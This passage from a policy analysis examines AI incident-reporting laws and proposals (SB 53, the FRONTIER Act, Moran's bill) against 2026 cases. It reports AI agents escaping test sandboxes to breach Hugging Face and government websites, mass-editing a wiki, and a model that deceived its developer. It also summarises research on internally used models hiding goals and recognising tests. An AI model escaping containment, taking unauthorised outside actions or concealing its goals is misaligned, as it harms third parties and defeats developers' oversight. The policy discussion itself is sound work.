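| Access to the model | A chance to test the model themselves, or to send testers they trust | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 | Failures in the company's own tests and daily work |

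The fight over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows why it matters whether a bill requires only reporting or imposes other requirements too. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) listed opponents including AI researchers at seven University of California campuses and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter when it wrote to Newsom about the bill. But SB 1047 also included audits and limits on release, and someone who opposed those provisions may have no objection to a company telling officials about a break-in.

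### What companies know and officials don't

Officials who may have to respond to a dangerous model know much less about it than the company that built it. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reporting narrows this gap, because companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events. They think the case for reporting is stronger when a technology changes quickly and has no settled best practice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer.

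The comparison with tobacco fits only partly. Cigarette makers knew about the danger and hid it, but OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to learn that one of its agents had got into an Australian government website. The working group accepts that developers can't fully understand their models' risks on their own. It also wants outside evaluators, because they are more numerous, varied and independent than a company's own staff. Developers' limited knowledge is therefore a reason for outside access to models as well as for reports.

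*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Google DeepMind and other institutions, cites early drafts of the EU AI Act, which didn't address general-purpose models at all, as an example of what happens when officials know too little. The researchers point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products. They propose that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the computing power and data involved, long before there is a model to release.

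Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report that governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they regulate too early, they may get stuck with ineffective rules, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious risks. Reports can provide the missing evidence without requiring companies to build their models a certain way. Some scholars worry that governments will collect disclosures and change nothing, which the California working group calls "transparency washing".

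### Models that stay inside the company

The most far-reaching argument for visibility comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. They think companies may stop selling their strongest models. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most expensive staff. A model that could do their work might give a company with hundreds of researchers the equivalent of tens of millions of them, and the company could gain more by using the model to build a better one than by selling access. Selling access would also help competitors with their own research and show them how far ahead the company was.

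Stix and colleagues describe two ways that internal use of AI models could go wrong. A model secretly pursuing its own goals could help train its successors and gather resources without its developer noticing anything wrong. Or, even if the models behaved well, the company could gain so much power that democratic institutions would struggle to control it.

Incident reports would help very little if a model successfully hid its goals or a company grew powerful with well-behaved models, because there would be no incident to report. Regular reports could at least show officials how much of the research the models were doing. Testers with access could look for hidden goals, though a model might recognise their tests.

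Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a system card before internal use begins, share it with selected staff and government agencies, and prepare joint emergency plans with governments. They suggest that a government could offer companies access to energy and better security in return for information. They found some precedent in rules on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which commonly involve sharing safety-critical information and limiting who can use the material.

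The prediction that companies will keep their best models to themselves had little evidence behind it in 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged. Apart from GPT-4 and Voice Engine, their examples included an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. That shows a delay, but not a plan to stop selling models. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after six weeks of internal use, but gave access only to selected partners. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena describe that prototype as more capable than anything the public could use. Developers still need revenue from customers to fund training, so they seem unlikely to stop selling models altogether soon. But even if every company eventually released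 its best models, officials could be unaware of the most capable one for months.

### Victims and warning time

The Hugging Face attack removed much of the doubt about whether an unreleased model can harm third parties. Arnold and Llerena stress that the attack harmed an uninvolved company before OpenAI had finished its tests. This argument supports incident notices more than the other two degrees of visibility.

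One reply is that a developer can tell the victim without involving a government. That works if the developer knows who the victim is and is willing to tell them. But one software flaw can expose many companies, and Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to warn all of them. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, which presumably exposed other users of the same software too.

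Officials may also need time to prepare for a model that hasn't harmed anyone. The IAPS proposal suggests that if a company reported new hacking or biological abilities, national security experts could ask for more tests or propose safeguards. An agency that learned of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities early in its internal use could have begun strengthening government computers. An incident report wouldn't have told the agency about those abilities, and a quarterly report might have arrived too late, which supports requiring prompt risk reports or access.

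Anthropic voluntarily provided some warning by giving the model to partners for defensive work and inviting government organisations to test it. A critic could say that this worked without a law, but Anthropic chose who got early access, and another developer could give it to no one.

Arnold and Llerena also object to laws that require companies to report only deaths or enormous damage, arguing that officials would learn little they didn't already know. This is slightly overstated, because officials might know that a power grid had failed without knowing that an AI model was responsible. But a report filed after the damage could help only with future attacks.

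Some supporters of visibility want companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety measures. They think this wide definition is reasonable because the reports would be short. The California working group, which also supports visibility, recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it as officials learn from the reports. It suggests giving agencies the power to widen the definition, which SB 53 doesn't do.

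### Theft of the reports

Thieves could use reports on unreleased models to learn what the models can do and where their defences are weak. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the industry group TechNet raised this objection to SB 53's internal-use summaries in a joint letter. They warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the reports, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

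The concern is reasonable, but the letter's evidence for it is weak. The letter says the California working group warned against this level of disclosure, and it quotes a passage about being careful with specific vulnerabilities. That passage is about publishing information, and the same part of the working group's report says companies can give sensitive commercial information to a government at little risk if the government can keep it secure.

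California officials would hold only a summary, which needn't describe how to defeat a particular safeguard. The IAPS proposal is riskier in this respect because it would send evidence of dangerous abilities to other developers and independent experts as well as governments, and each new recipient is another possible target. That evidence would include results on whether a model can help someone make a controlled pathogen. The researchers would share details of training methods only with governments, and they suggest that a developer could send its most sensitive findings to only some agencies.

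Officials don't need a copy of a model's weights to have access to the model. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, its staff worked at OpenAI's offices. Access would be the most dangerous degree of visibility if it meant sending the weights to a government, because anyone who stole them would have the model itself.

The three industry groups proposed that developers shouldn't have to disclose any confidential or proprietary information. That would solve the problem of theft, but it would also let developers withhold almost everything worth knowing about an unreleased model.

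### Whether officials could use what they received

The IAPS proposal says that a government recipient needs good security, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to respond. It calls this combination a "muscle" that governments have yet to develop.

Officials could receive too many reports, as the FDA did. The California working group cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though the group thinks the benefits probably far exceed the cost. For AI, the risk of overload depends on how much the government asks to see. If five large developers each sent a summary every quarter, an agency would have 20 to read a year. But in the autumn of 2026, companies and researchers were reportedly looking into tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, and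 an agency couldn't cope with a separate notice for each one.

Officials could also misread raw test results. Suppose a company reported that a model had escaped from its sandbox in nine of ten attempts. The model might have been out of control, or it might have done what its testers asked. To tell which, an official would have to know the model's instructions, how strong the sandbox was and which safeguards were switched off. This is a good reason to let officials ask follow-up questions, which SB 53 doesn't do.

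Early findings can also be wrong. The three industry groups complained that "all facts may not be known within 15 days of discovery", and between July and September 2026 Anthropic did change its explanation of its models' break-ins. But SB 53 lets developers amend their reports, so they can send what they know and correct it later.

The groups also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. This would be fair for a form with a missing date, but a company that hadn't reported an incident at all could wait to see whether anyone noticed and then file without penalty.

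Supporters of visibility raise perhaps the best practical objection. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay in a state agency with limited authority, society will bear the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. They think states often lack the expertise and political legitimacy to deal with threats to national security, and they criticise state laws for restricting how agencies share what they learn about internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

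Both want stronger laws, but an opponent could use the same facts to argue that California shouldn't collect the information at all. That argument is weakest for incident notices, because even an agency with few powers can phone a victim. It is stronger for summaries that officials can't check or easily pass on, and strongest for access, which an agency can't use without testers.

Sharing information between governments could fix part of this. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the US should use this provision, which might let American officials get information about American models from the Commission.

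### Favours and pressure

An official who knows what a company is about to release, and where the model is weak, could tip off a competitor. The official could also threaten to publicise a failure unless the company changed something unrelated, such as how its chatbot answers political questions. The IAPS proposal lists misuse by the intended recipients as a hazard, which is one reason it recommends that those recipients be independent.

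Independence may be hard to achieve because few people have the necessary expertise. The Carnegie report notes that one of its writers has since joined Cal OES, which receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which must file them. One of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. None of this suggests misconduct, but it shows how closely the people who write about, receive and file incident reports may know one another.

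The more officials can see before release, the more scope they have to pressure a company. An incident notice tells them about one embarrassing event, which the company may have disclosed anyway. A series of risk reports could reveal the company's plans, and access would let officials look for weaknesses themselves.

The danger of favouritism would remain without a reporting law. Companies already brief officials privately, and the White House has kept the text of its August 2026 framework secret. Such arrangements give officials more room for favours than they would have under a published duty that applies equally to every large developer.

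### Compelled speech

In the US, a company can also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, because it forces the company to speak. The outcome depends a good deal on which of three standards a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain them:

| Standard | When it applies | What the government must show |
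|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; laws rarely survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny | To commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a Supreme Court case | To factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

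xAI is testing these standards in its challenge to a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He reasoned that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models on the market (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny and said it was too early to decide whether the law required too much. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that he still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

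xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could affect SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has taken California's side. It argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

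California's argument may be harder to make for unreleased models. Judge Bernal's reasoning depended on customers comparing products, and a confidential report about a model they can't buy doesn't help them do that. A company could therefore argue for strict scrutiny. The state could reply that its interest is public safety rather than informing customers, but under the Ninth Circuit's approach the lower standards apply only to commercial speech.

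Whether a reporting requirement survives in court also depends on what the report must contain. The California working group notes that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The date of a break-in and a description of it should qualify. SB 53 also makes the developer explain why an event counts as a critical safety incident, which may mean giving an opinion on whether catastrophic risk has increased. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online companies report on risks to children, partly because it required them "to opine" on harmful content. Limiting incident reports to what happened would make the requirement easier to defend in court and would probably make the reports more useful to officials.

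SB 53 requires a company to summarize only the internal-use assessments it has made, so the state isn't directly forcing it to form an opinion. Requiring a minimum assessment, as Arnold and Llerena propose, would improve the reports but make the law easier to challenge.

Access to a model is less obviously a matter of speech. Companies might instead rely on property rights, as xAI also does in claiming that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that the judge found xAI's trade-secret arguments too general, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. A company would probably find it harder to show that it had lost a secret if only a few officials, bound to confidentiality, had seen it.

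### Cost

A coalition that included the Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association opposed the original version of New York's RAISE Act, partly because companies may hesitate to offer advanced tools in the state. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, the groups say they prefer enforcing existing laws against misuse to "broad, pre-emptive regulation of foundational models". Officials can use existing laws to punish someone who misuses a model, but they won't necessarily learn through those laws about a model that misbehaved by itself in a test.

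The California working group argues that sharing most of the information it wants disclosed would be a fairly small burden because companies already have it. More generally, it thinks AI companies could become more open with little or no harm to security, trade secrets or innovation, because the industry's practices are still immature. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic similarly says the law would formalise what it and many other developers already do. That argument is more convincing for companies that already publish a lot. Anthropic also benefits if its competitors have to do the same work.

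Incident reports take little work when there are few incidents, but the staff who know most about an incident are usually the ones trying to stop it. The short first notice that Arnold and Llerena propose would reduce the burden on them. Regular reports take more work, and the three industry groups called SB 53's three-month schedule unnecessary. But the law already allows another reasonable schedule, which addresses much of their objection.

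Giving testers access is likely to burden developers the most, because testers need time with a model while its developer wants to use or release it. The 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for evaluators would have taken up about two-thirds of Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use. But testers can work while staff use the model, so the delay could be much shorter.

The California working group suggests that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This would save money and reward testing, but it would excuse developers from reporting what their tests had missed, and the tests of Mythos Preview missed its worst behaviour.

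Some sceptics of regulation accept the less burdensome forms of visibility. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* for choosing disclosure and incident reporting over rigid technical requirements or approval before release. It expects the reports to help legislators write better rules later. The three industry groups opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, but their letter's main requests on incident reports were a more flexible deadline and lighter penalties.

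## Proposed reporting rules tested against the known incidents

Lawmakers, researchers and AI companies proposed several new reporting rules in 2026. Most would cover more of the period before release than the state laws do. The proposals differ mainly in which events a developer would have to report, so this section compares them by checking which of the year's incidents each would cover.

### Bills in Congress

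The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the state laws' four categories of critical safety incident but drops the harm requirement from two of them. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model would both be reportable as soon as the developer learned of them. The deception category still requires materially increased catastrophic risk.

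The bill doesn't define "loss of control". A model that reaches the open internet against its developer's wishes is arguably out of control, but the developer could reply that staff were able to shut it down at any moment. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add containment language because of the Hugging Face attack. A clear definition of a containment failure would settle whether such a case counts.

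The bill would require developers to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The duty and the fines, up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, would apply to every frontier developer, whereas California and New York fine only large ones. The bill may not cover some incidents before release, because it applies to models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a lawyer could argue that a prototype in a closed test is neither. That argument would be weak if the prototype had attacked another company, but stronger if it had deceived only its developer.

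Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of "an assessment" of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepted. This wording seems to assume that an assessment exists, unlike the states' wording, which refers to "any" assessment. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, who would cover internal use and report at least every six months.

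According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. It would stop states from imposing their own new incident-reporting duties, and the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of this provision. An event outside the federal definition might then go unreported everywhere in the US.

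The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would widen incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan's version may have better prospects next year. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce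 theirs.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced a broader reporting bill in June, before the Hugging Face attack. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. Their developers would have seven days to report a model that tried to evade oversight, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. They would also have to report stolen weights, credible attempts to steal them, and dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon. An official would have heard about Mythos Preview's hacking abilities if the department had covered that model.

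Moran's bill also covers near misses, but only when the harm was serious and reasonably likely, and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as luck or a third party. Wei and Heim use a much wider working definition that includes any event that could have led to real-world harm but didn't. For a capable model, that could cover almost any misbehaviour.

Under the bill, no one could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it. Officials also couldn't base enforcement or regulation of that company on the report, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or respond to a danger. Victims could still sue using information they obtained independently. This is close to the safe harbor that seems most sensible, although the ban on using reports for regulation is broader than necessary. The bill had not become law by December.

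Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill in October. The bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. In such a case, the department could ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill reflects proposals Anthropic had made since June, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

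Published descriptions of the draft don't define a major safety incident, so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack or Anthropic's own break-ins would qualify. On 5 November Baker Botts described the draft as early, private and one of several competing proposals.

### Proposals from researchers and OpenAI

In September, Zaheed Kara of GovAI made seven recommendations for improving the state and EU rules. Two concern what companies report. Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The other five deal mostly with learning from incidents:

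- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it;
- rules on what data developers must preserve;
- a pilot of safe harbors for early and candid reports;
- plans to fix failures, with follow-up by officials and lessons shared across the industry.

Tracing would help most in cases like RubyGems.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on which information is most likely to change how officials or the public understand risk. Unexpected events, safety failures and newly revealed dangerous abilities would qualify, as would model theft and loss of control, even without harm. An agency would adjust the list over time, because a type of event becomes less informative once people understand it well. This principle seems the best account of what reports are for, but it would be hard to enforce by itself. A company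 can't easily know what would surprise an official, and could always claim that an awkward event had taught it nothing new, so the agency would have to turn the principle into a list of events.

OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, as Khan (2026) explains in an annotated reading of the same name. If Congress copied the states' definitions unchanged, the Hugging Face attack would still fall below the threshold. OpenAI made this proposal before the attack, and in October Jason Kwon told the Australian parliament that the company would support mandatory disclosure. That leaves open which events before release it would want a law to cover.

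### Five events and four triggers

The table below applies four possible triggers to four of the 2026 cases and one invented theft. In the theft, a hacker copies the weights of an unreleased model and nobody has used them yet. The verdicts are an original reading of the wording and the published facts, and no regulator or court has endorsed them. The triggers are:

1. Actual harm, as in three of SB 53's four categories. The deception category doesn't require harm, so this trigger leaves it out.
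2. Increased risk of catastrophe without harm, as in SB 1047, which also listed theft of weights.
3. Any action by a model on an outside system that its developer hadn't authorised.
4. The drug-trial test, under which an event must be serious, unexpected and suspected of being caused by the model. "Serious" here means real damage to a person or organisation, or an event that would probably have led to such damage if nobody had stepped in.

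| Event | Actual harm | Increased risk | Unauthorised outside action | Drug-trial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| German wiki | No | Probably not | Yes, though arguable | No |
| Visa forms | No | No | Yes | No |
| Paused internal model | No | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| Theft of unreleased weights | No | Probably | No | No |

The actual-harm trigger misses all five events. The trigger for outside actions catches three but misses the theft, because the hacker acted, not the model. The drug-trial test misses it for a similar reason, since stealing a vial of an experimental drug doesn't cause a side effect in any patient. Only the increased-risk trigger is likely to catch the theft, which is probably the event of the five that officials would most want to hear about immediately.

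The Hugging Face breach is hard to judge under the increased-risk trigger partly because the risk changed over time. Many organisations download models from Hugging Face, so agents with access to its systems might have been able to tamper with software that others rely on. The risk of large-scale harm was arguably higher until Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI confirmed its role. The breach probably meets the trigger if the test is whether it raised the risk while it was happening, but OpenAI could argue that the danger had passed if the test is whether the risk was still higher when the developer had to decide whether to report. A law could avoid this problem by stating that the test applies to the risk during the event.

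The wiki is hard to judge under the third trigger because "unauthorised" could mean without the website's permission or without the developer's. Anyone may edit DseWiki, so the agents arguably did nothing the site prohibited, but as far as anyone knows, OpenAI hadn't given them permission to post there. The same ambiguity affects the visa forms, since the State Department invites the public to submit them. The trigger works better if it depends on the developer's permission, because the developer can check what it allowed. It would then include some harmless events, but a rule that depended on each website's terms would require a legal opinion before every report.

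The model that OpenAI paused in July is the hardest case for the drug-trial test. Staff had to intervene, which suggests the event was serious, but nobody has shown that damage would have followed otherwise. The event would also count as expected, and so not be reportable, if OpenAI had already listed such behaviour as a known problem.

Any trigger based on outside systems would also miss this case. Combining the third trigger with two named events, theft of weights and evasion of the developer's controls, would catch all five incidents. The FRONTIER Act contains most of this combination. It clearly covers the theft, and it covers the breach if escaping from a test counts as "loss of control", which the Act does not define. Whether it covers the wiki and the visa forms also depends on what that phrase means. Whether it covers the paused model depends on whether the model's deception increased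 catastrophic risk.

Moran's bill would clearly cover the theft and the paused model if the department had designated the models involved. It might miss the breach because it excludes behaviour elicited solely by an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception in the state laws concerns deception, but Moran's exception also covers gaining unauthorised access, which a hacking test is meant to elicit. OpenAI could argue that its agents did what the test was meant to elicit. The better reading is that the test was designed to elicit attacks on a practice target, not on a real company, but the drafters could easily make that explicit.

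### How many reports each trigger would produce

The actual-harm trigger would produce almost no reports, so there would be little noise and almost no information. The increased-risk trigger would probably produce a handful a year, with little noise, but officials couldn't tell how many events a company had considered and dismissed.

The trigger for outside actions would produce many more reports. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations. If five large developers each sent 100 notices a year and an official spent two hours on each, the work would take 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year, which one agency could manage. If only 14 percent of the notices were informative, as FDA reviewers found for a sample of drug reports, officials would receive about 70 useful ones a year.

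The total depends heavily on what counts as one event. Agents made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki, and a rule read literally could require a report on each. A sensible rule would let a developer report related actions from the same test together, and the 20 visa applications might then need only one or two reports. A developer could abuse this by combining unrelated failures, so a combined report should give the number of runs and outside systems involved.

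Moran's bill could produce the most reports because it covers attempts. A model that tries to open a forbidden file and fails has arguably attempted to get around a safeguard. If companies had reported 20,000 of the episodes under review in the autumn, reading the reports at two hours each would have taken about 20 officials a year. The bill directs the Commerce Department to minimise undue burden, so the department might be able to set a higher threshold for reporting by regulation. Otherwise, attempts that a developer's controls stopped would be better reported as a periodic count than individually.

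The drug-trial test would probably produce fewer reports than the trigger for outside actions, because it excludes trivial events. But deciding whether an event is serious and unexpected takes judgement, and AI developers might not report doubtful cases because they have less to fear from officials than drug companies do.

### A short notice and a full report

A two-step duty would make a broad trigger more manageable. After any unauthorised outside action, theft of weights or evasion of controls, the developer could be required to send a short notice saying what its model did, to which systems, when, whether it was still happening and whether the victim knew. It would send a full report with an analysis of the cause only if the event did damage or plausibly increased catastrophic risk, or if officials asked for one. The wiki and visa-form incidents would normally require only the notice,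 while the other three would probably require a full report.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a notice within 72 hours would have been due by about 15 August, nearly four weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. Wanting to understand more of the facts would justify delaying the full report but not the notice. A notice to a US agency wouldn't have reached the Australian government directly, so the duty should include telling the victim.

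Notices could also have alerted officials before the Hugging Face attack. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack began, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If those agents did anything on an outside system, the company would have had to file a notice then. Before OpenAI restarted its tests in July, an official might have asked whether it had fixed the problem. It is hard to know whether that would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's staff knew of the problem and restarted the tests anyway.

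Arnold and Llerena think that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow a more relaxed timetable, though they also suggest a short first notice in some cases. A relaxed timetable is reasonable for the analysis, which took OpenAI until late August, but too slow for the victim.

Moran's bill has most of the two-step structure. It requires an initial report even when the facts are incomplete, and further reports as important new information comes in. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report "as necessary" but sets no deadline for a complete account. The first notice should contain only facts, because early explanations can turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic's did.

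The main drawback of a two-step duty is that even a one-page notice can become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers may insist on reviewing it and slow it down. Limits on how notices can be used, like those in Moran's bill, would reduce the problem. The duty also can't make a company look for incidents sooner.

### Who would have to report

The state laws and Moran's bill bind only the developer. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also bind some outsiders, but only in extreme cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A contractor that builds tests, such as Irregular, wouldn't necessarily be a verifier, because verifiers assess the largest companies' safety practices as a whole. Even if it were, it probably wouldn't have had to report Anthropic's break-ins, because none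 of them threatened fifty lives or a billion dollars of damage.

The developer should have the main duty to report, because it has the model, most of the logs and the authority to stop the test. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report an incident at an evaluator's site, since the duty covers any incident involving its models. But the 72-hour reporting period would start only once the developer knew enough about the incident, and an evaluator could delay that start indefinitely by saying nothing.

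One solution is to require evaluators to tell the developer within a day of finding an unauthorised action, and to notify the government themselves if the developer hasn't done so within a few more days. The government would usually receive one notice per event, and the evaluator wouldn't have to decide whether the event was serious. The law would also have to override confidentiality clauses in testing contracts. Some evaluators might still stay silent to avoid losing a client, so it would be reasonable to penalise evaluators who fail to pass on what they know, provided they had a safe harbor for reporting in good faith.

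The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially through the same channel developers use. A contractor's employee or a volunteer searching the internet could file a report without waiting for the company, which would have suited the wiki and RubyGems cases. But the Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but not the public's.

Congress couldn't easily require foreign government evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, to report to US officials. US officials would learn what happened in the institute's tests of Mythos 5 from Anthropic or through an agreement between the two governments. A developer's reporting duty should therefore cover what its evaluators tell it, wherever they ran the tests.
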